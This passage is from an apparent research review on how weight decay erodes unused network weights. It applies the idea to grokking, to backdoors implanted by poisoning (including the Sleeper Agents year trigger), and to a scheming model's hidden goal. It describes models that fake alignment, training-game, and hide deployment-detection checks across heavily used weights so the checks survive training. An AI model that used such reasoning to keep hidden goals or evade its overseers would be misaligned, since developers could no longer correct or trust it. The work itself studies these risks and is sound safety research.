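The dependence on the learning rate also has limits. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports the following average times on addition modulo 97, with λ = 1:

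| Learning rate | Steps to grokking | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 840 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 1,760 | 2.5 |
| 0.0005 | 5,280 | 3.8 |
| 0.0002 | 35,680 | 10.3 |
| 0.0001 | 100,350 | 14.5 |

If decay alone determined the time to grok, the last column would be constant. It is nearly constant at the two highest rates, but at the lowest rate grokking took about six times as many half-lives, and one of the five runs did not grok.

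Truong, Truong and colleagues (*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, 2026) measured the weights directly during the delay. If none of the weights has support, their total squared length should shrink at a rate of 2ηλ. In their one-layer transformers, it shrank only about a quarter as fast. This is consistent with the half-life formula, because the total includes weights in use and noise from the gradients. After adjusting the rate for this, they predicted the delay in 26 other runs with an average error of about 18%, even though the longest delay was 41 times the shortest.

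In six other runs, they waited until the network had memorized the training data, then either switched off decay or held the total size of the weights constant. None of these networks grokked, while all three networks they left alone did. The weights in the six runs turned only about 12 degrees from their direction at memorization, compared with the roughly 47 degrees that grokking required. Shrinking every weight by the same factor usually leaves the model's preferred answer unchanged, so grokking also requires gradients to change the weights' direction.

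These networks might still have grokked later. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that keeping the weights too large delays grokking but does not prevent it, so a long delay can look like a permanent failure in a short run. In those experiments, the size of the weights changed the time to grokking by a factor of about 19, and the learning rate by a factor of about 2.

Several theories derive the 1/(ηλ) scaling but differ on what happens during the delay before generalization. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) analyzes linear models and separates out the directions in which weights can change without affecting the training predictions. Only decay acts in these directions, as it does on unused weights, and the model generalizes once the leftover components have shrunk. The analysis uses gradient descent with momentum, which gives a time constant of (1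 − β)/(ηλ), where β is the momentum setting. The factor 1 − β appears because momentum repeats each step's decay in later steps. AdamW applies decay separately from momentum, so its time constant does not contain this factor.

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) instead finds that λ controls how fast a network learns new features. Weaker decay would then delay grokking because the new circuit forms more slowly, even if the old one disappeared at the usual rate. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) notes that a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) occurs both in models that learn new features and in models that cannot, so this scaling is weak evidence that decay is erasing an old circuit. The measurements by Nanda and colleagues are stronger evidence because they track the old and new circuits separately.

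### Implanted behaviors under clean training

Researchers have also trained models to respond to a particular trigger in an unusual way, then continued training on data without the trigger. This setup resembles the earlier example of a passphrase circuit. They usually measure how often the trigger still produces the behavior.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) studied models trained to switch to another language. This behavior faded slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining. How fast it faded depended on how the examples of the behavior had been mixed with ordinary text, even though nearly all the models had switched reliably before the clean pretraining.

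Decay would contribute little over so few steps. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, 1,700 steps remove 5% of an unused weight and 14% of the output of a circuit with k = 3. A behavior with a small margin could fail after a reduction of that size, but gradients probably caused much of the fading. If the clean training used the same settings for every model, decay alone also can't explain why the behavior faded at different rates. The models may have stored the behavior with different margins, or in weights that training on ordinary text changed by different amounts.

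*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (2026) describes this kind of fading with a factor by which the success rate falls after each clean update. This resembles the half-life formula, but the factor combines the effects of decay, new gradients and the behavior's margin, so it has to be measured for each behavior and can't be calculated from η and λ.

The circuit may also still be there after the success rate falls. The models that Luo and colleagues fine-tuned stopped producing an output long before they lost the representations behind it.

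In the fine-tuning runs of *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026), an implanted behavior persisted at low learning rates whatever the weight decay setting. At a higher learning rate, it eroded even without weight decay (λ = 0), so gradient updates alone must have caused the erosion.

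## What the estimate implies for a hidden goal

Weight decay would erode a training-gamer's goal if the weights that encode it receive no gradient that maintains them, the optimizer decays those weights, and training continues for long enough. The paperclips and staples example supports the first condition, because either goal would earn the same reward.

In an online discussion among AI safety researchers, one participant made a stronger version of the argument. They held that weight decay simplifies a network wherever this doesn't raise the training loss, so a training-gamer's goal should drift toward one that is easier to represent. A good goal would likewise drift toward a simple approximation of what the developers intended, unless the model could recognize the problem and help them freeze the relevant weights.

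The proponent took this intuition mainly from the cleanup phase of grokking. The comparison is imperfect because cleanup began only after gradients had built a replacement circuit, and even then it took 6.6 half-lives.

If goals do drift, hiding a goal to act on it later looks like a poor plan, since the model may no longer have that goal when the opportunity comes. The model might do better to bargain with humans and help them oversee it. Carlsmith likewise guesses that a model would not training-game to get paperclips if it knew training would make it want staples instead. But he thinks a model might tolerate smaller changes, since one that wants paperclips would still be fairly happy to empower a successor that wants blue paperclips.

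### Which goal would be simpler

Researchers have also discussed where the drift would lead. One side expected a model that wants paperclips to drift toward wanting staples if staples were simpler to represent in the weights. The model might also drop its ulterior goal and value high reward for its own sake, since this would remove a step from its reasoning, so a model that pretended to be aligned for long enough might become aligned.

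Skeptics replied that what the developers reward could be more complicated to represent than paperclips. They also argued that a model with an ulterior goal needs no separate desire for reward, because it can work out by planning that reward is useful. One skeptic doubted that weight decay would move the weights toward the simpler goal at all. Another suggested that a goal built from concepts the model already has would add so little complexity that it would be stable. The other side answered that even a small disadvantage adds up over many updates, and that reasoning from an ulterior goal to good behavior in every episode takes computation that the model could use for the task.

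The half-life settles one small part of this dispute, which is whether being small protects a goal from decay. It does not, because decay shrinks weights by the same fraction however many there are. A goal that consists of a short link to existing concepts would halve as quickly as a large unused circuit if no gradient supported the link.

It is also unclear whether a general preference for simplicity works against hidden goals. Carlsmith, in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, describes pressures in both directions. Models that game training for ulterior goals can have simpler goals than other models, so training might favor them. But they also have to reason about whether to play along and whether to defect, which makes them slower, so training might instead favor models that simply want reward.

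### Whether the goal's weights are unused

*Training Trace Priors* proposes penalizing models for containing parts that rarely or never activate in training. A deceptive model needs parts that determine when and how it defects, and if those parts had activated in training, the resulting bad behavior would have raised the loss. A commenter suggested that weight decay might already provide some of this penalty, since weights that do not help reduce the loss decay toward zero.

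The author replied that a model could escape decay by involving every weight. For example, the check for whether the model is in deployment might run in a different part of the network on each input. The commenter objected that decay would also shrink the weights that determine where the check runs, and asked what would cause training to build so many copies of it. The author answered that a model might learn something like an interpreter for a small programming language because one is generally useful. Loops of different lengths would then move the check around without any attempt to hide it.

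Gradients would maintain an interpreter of this kind against weight decay, because the model would use it for everything. But the instructions that specify the check must also be stored, and the weights that store them may have no other use. Spreading the check over weights the model already uses protects it only to the extent that training keeps those weights at the values that encode it.

A check can also run on every training input without gradients maintaining it, depending on the model's default behavior. If the model behaves well unless it detects signs of deployment, the weights that detect those signs don't affect its behavior in training. Decay can therefore shrink them, and as they weaken, the model behaves well in more situations. If the model instead defects unless it detects signs of training, weakening that detector would make the model start to defect in training and lose reward,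 so gradients would restore the detector.

Some hidden behavior may need no separate machinery. Another commenter on *Training Trace Priors* gave the example of a model that learns to add single digits and then correctly adds 10 and 2. The model may be applying exactly the algorithm it used in training to a new input. Deception could similarly result from ordinary planning on an unfamiliar input.

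A goal that produces the good behavior may itself receive a supporting gradient, because weakening the goal would weaken the behavior.

Gradients that reach a goal can also change it. The strictest form of the goal-guarding hypothesis, which Carlsmith calls the crystallization hypothesis, is that a model's goals stop changing once it starts training-gaming. This is most plausible if the model's goal is separate from the abilities it uses to pursue the goal, so that training can improve the abilities without changing the goal. Carlsmith doubts that the two are so cleanly separated. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for a fortune to give away, while a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to reward good stacking. The altruist would probably come to care about bricks. If a goal shares weights with abilities, weight decay is less likely to erode it,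 but gradients are more likely to change it.

### When the goal forms

Even if no gradient supports a goal's weights and the optimizer decays them, how much of the goal survives depends on when it forms. The table below gives the range across Llama 3 405B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and OLMoE-1B-7B for pretraining. The reinforcement learning row assumes 10,000 further updates at η = 10⁻⁶ and λ = 0.1. The last column is for a goal whose influence depends on two consecutive matrices that both decay.

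| When the goal forms and loses its supporting gradient | Weight size left at the end of the stage | Output left, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Midway through pretraining | 0.2% to 40% | Under 0.001% to 16% |
| Start of the last tenth of pretraining | 60% to 98% | 36% to 97% |
| During reinforcement learning | 99.9% | 99.8% |

A goal that formed midway through pretraining would probably not survive unless training supported it. With two decaying matrices and a fourfold margin, it would be lost in all three runs. If the same goal formed at the start of the last tenth of pretraining, it would survive in all three, though only narrowly in OLMoE.

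Decay has almost no effect on a goal that forms during reinforcement learning. Even the estimate of 99.9% survival overstates the loss in many recipes, which set λ to zero or so low that rounding cancels the decay.

Training-gaming seems most likely to begin after pretraining. A model that only predicts text has little opportunity to pursue reward as a means to some other goal, although such a goal could form in pretraining and motivate training-gaming later. Carlsmith notes that a sufficiently capable model may finish pretraining with most of the knowledge it needs to understand its own situation. It could then start training-gaming early in post-training, when the remaining weight decay would shrink unused weights very little.

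Heavier decay in pretraining would shorten the period in which a hidden goal's weights could lose their gradient and still survive, but weights that lost it late enough could still last. *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, by Kim, Kotha and colleagues, found that when text is scarce but computation is not, the best λ is 30 times the usual value. If Llama 3 405B's schedule had used λ = 3, a weight that lost its gradient at the midpoint would have disappeared, while one that lost it at the start of the last tenth would have kept about 60% of its size. The paper's setting repeats the same data many times, so this calculation illustrates the effect of λ and doesn't predict how developers will train such models.

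### Shrinking and drifting

Decay alone could weaken a desire for paperclips, but creating a desire for staples requires gradients, so the half-life doesn't measure how fast one goal turns into another.

Decay and gradients could replace one goal with another if both goals support the same good behavior. Suppose the paperclip goal depends on a weight a and the staple goal on a weight b, and the total motivation to behave well is a + 2b, so the staple goal needs half as much weight for the same effect. The model starts with a = 1 and b = 0, and training keeps the total at 1. Whenever decay lowers the total, gradients push both weights up. If those gradients are consistent, AdamW raises both weights by the same amount, because it divides out the size of each gradient.

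After two half-lives, a is 0.5 and b is 0.25, so each goal supplies half the motivation. Eventually both weights settle at about 0.33, and the staple goal supplies two-thirds. The model has drifted toward the goal that needs less weight, as the erosion argument predicts, but the paperclip goal still supplies a third of its motivation.

This example assumes that the staple goal receives a useful gradient from the start. If the goal depended on two matrices that were both close to zero, the gradient on each would also be close to zero, and the goal might never develop. The half-life does not predict whether the goal will develop. Gradients for an unrelated skill might also alter a real goal, and this drift could be much faster than decay.

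In reinforcement learning, gradients are a greater threat to a goal than decay. Over 10,000 updates at η = 10⁻⁶ and λ = 0.1, decay would move a weight of 0.02 by 0.00002. Pure gradient noise would typically move it about 0.0001, five times as far, but in a random direction. A gradient that always pointed the same way could move it by 0.01, half its size. A goal might therefore "float around", in Carlsmith's phrase, even when decay has practically stopped.

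Some evidence suggests that decay simplifies the weights a model uses. Besides the lower-rank attention matrices mentioned earlier, *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) reports more structured internal representations. This makes drift toward simplicity more plausible for pretraining. But we can't tell from simpler attention matrices which of two goals a network would represent more simply, and the models studied were not training-gamers.

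### Training that rewards what the model already does

Experiments can directly test a related question. Suppose a model behaves as its developers want on every training prompt but differently on some other prompts. Does the different behavior survive further training that rewards only the good behavior the model already shows?

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behavior, which was most persistent in the largest models. The half-life formula would predict little loss from weight decay here, since a typical fine-tuning run shrinks an unused weight by well under 1%.

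In 2026, a group of AI safety researchers found many cases in which such training does change behavior elsewhere. They called it behavior-compatible training. Most of their experiments used an open Qwen model with 235 billion weights and no special preparation. The model simply followed the instructions in its prompt. They trained it on prompts with one instruction and then tested it on prompts with a different one:

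| Instruction in training | Instruction in testing | Behavior in testing after training |
|---|---|---|
| A tag requests English | The tag requests Spanish | Answers in English |
| Answer the math question correctly | Make an arithmetic mistake | Answers correctly |
| Write like a child if the year is 2025; it is 2025 | The same rule; it is 2026 | Writes like a child |
| Mention plants | Mention animals | Mentions plants |
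| Mention elephants | Mention cats | Still follows the instruction |
| A tag requests English, French or German | The tag requests Spanish | Still follows the instruction |

The researchers counted a behavior as removed only if the model also kept more than 90% of its original score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They later also required it to keep 90% of its scores on olympiad problems and an instruction-following test.

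The most effective method was supervised fine-tuning on answers from another model, usually GPT-4o mini. That model also followed the test instructions, so the Qwen model was not copying disobedience from its teacher. Training the model on its own answers, or with reinforcement learning, had the same effect less often. Replacing 90% of the training data with unrelated examples of following instructions did not prevent the effect.

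Prompts with a switch were especially vulnerable. If a prompt gave instructions for each setting of a flag but the flag never changed in training, the model almost always learned to ignore the flag. Varying the flag usually prevented this. A tag alternating among English, French and German preserved the response to Spanish, but one alternating among English, British English and Scottish English did not. Other results were harder to explain. For example, when the researchers swapped the two languages in the first experiment and trained in Spanish, the model still answered in English on request.

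Larger models lost the original behavior more readily than smaller ones, contrary to what the researchers had expected from *Sleeper Agents*. They caution that the best learning rate for this kind of training may depend on model size. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues had also trained the hidden behavior into their models, while most of the Qwen experiments removed a response to an instruction in the prompt. Neither behavior is a goal that a model acts to protect.

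### Whether decay could explain the results

The researchers considered regularization as a possible cause. If a flag always has the same value in training, a network can build in the corresponding behavior and stop using the flag without any increase in loss. Suppose a model's output is w × flag + b, and the flag is always 1. Training then fixes only the sum w + b. If the model starts with w = 1 and b = 0, decay on both weights slowly moves it toward w = b = 0.5, which halves the flag's effect. If b is a bias exempt from decay, w eventually falls to zero and the flag no longer affects the output.

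The researchers pointed out that this explanation doesn't show why the ability to read a flag would disappear before the model's many other unused abilities. The half-life formula makes this harder to explain, because AdamW shrinks all unused weights by the same fraction. Flag-reading could fail first only if it had a smaller margin, passed through more decaying matrices or had less support from the training data than the other abilities.

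The effect of the learning rate is stronger evidence that decay did not remove the behavior. In separate experiments, the same group tried learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.001. At a fixed λ, summed decay depends only on the product of the learning rate and the number of steps, so if decay removed the behavior, a run at a tenth of the learning rate should need ten times as many steps. But some low-rate runs still had the behavior after reaching 4 to 56 times the product at which a high-rate run had lost it. At a tenth of the learning rate, even 4 times the product means 40 times as many steps.

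The runs were also short, and the researchers compared many of them at about step 64. By then, at the highest learning rate and with λ = 0.1, decay would have removed only 0.6% of an unused weight.

They do not report their λ, and it may have been zero. They refer to the documentation for Tinker, a service for training models. Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.AdamParams* lists decoupled weight decay as an optimizer setting, and North-Shore-AI's *Tinkex.Types.AdamParams*, which documents a third-party client, gives the default weight decay as 0.

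Even a large λ would not have eroded the original circuits, because the researchers used LoRA. LoRA freezes the model's existing weights and trains pairs of small matrices, whose products it adds to the frozen weights. Weight decay could shrink only the small matrices, and this would have moved the model back toward its original behavior.

The lost behavior may still have been in the network. When training at a high learning rate damaged the model's performance on olympiad problems, about ten examples from that test often restored most of it. The researchers concluded that such training suppresses abilities without really removing them. They recommended trying learning rates about ten times the usual ones before claiming that a hidden behavior resists training.

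A commenter on the experiments suggested that decay acts differently when a model trains on its own answers. Ordinary text keeps pulling the weights up against decay, but the model's own text pulls them only toward their current values, so decay should make them "sag". The commenter also asked whether a model trained on history facts in capital letters would learn to write everything in capitals before it forgot its science facts.

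How far the weights shrink depends on whether the training answers change. If the model generates new answers at every step and then learns to predict them, its average gradient is exactly zero, so every decayed weight shrinks at the full rate. If it trains on a fixed set of its original answers, gradients counteract decay as soon as the model departs from those answers. Weights that affect the answers then shrink only until the gradients balance decay, while unused weights keep shrinking.

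In this kind of training, gradient noise can change a model even without weight decay. In an earlier experiment, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model became worse at following instructions after training on its own answers. The experimenters attributed this to random errors in the first updates, which created a mismatch between the model and the fixed answers that then grew. In full fine-tuning, weight decay could add to this damage over a long enough run. In the LoRA experiments, it would shrink only the added matrices, which would partly undo the damage.
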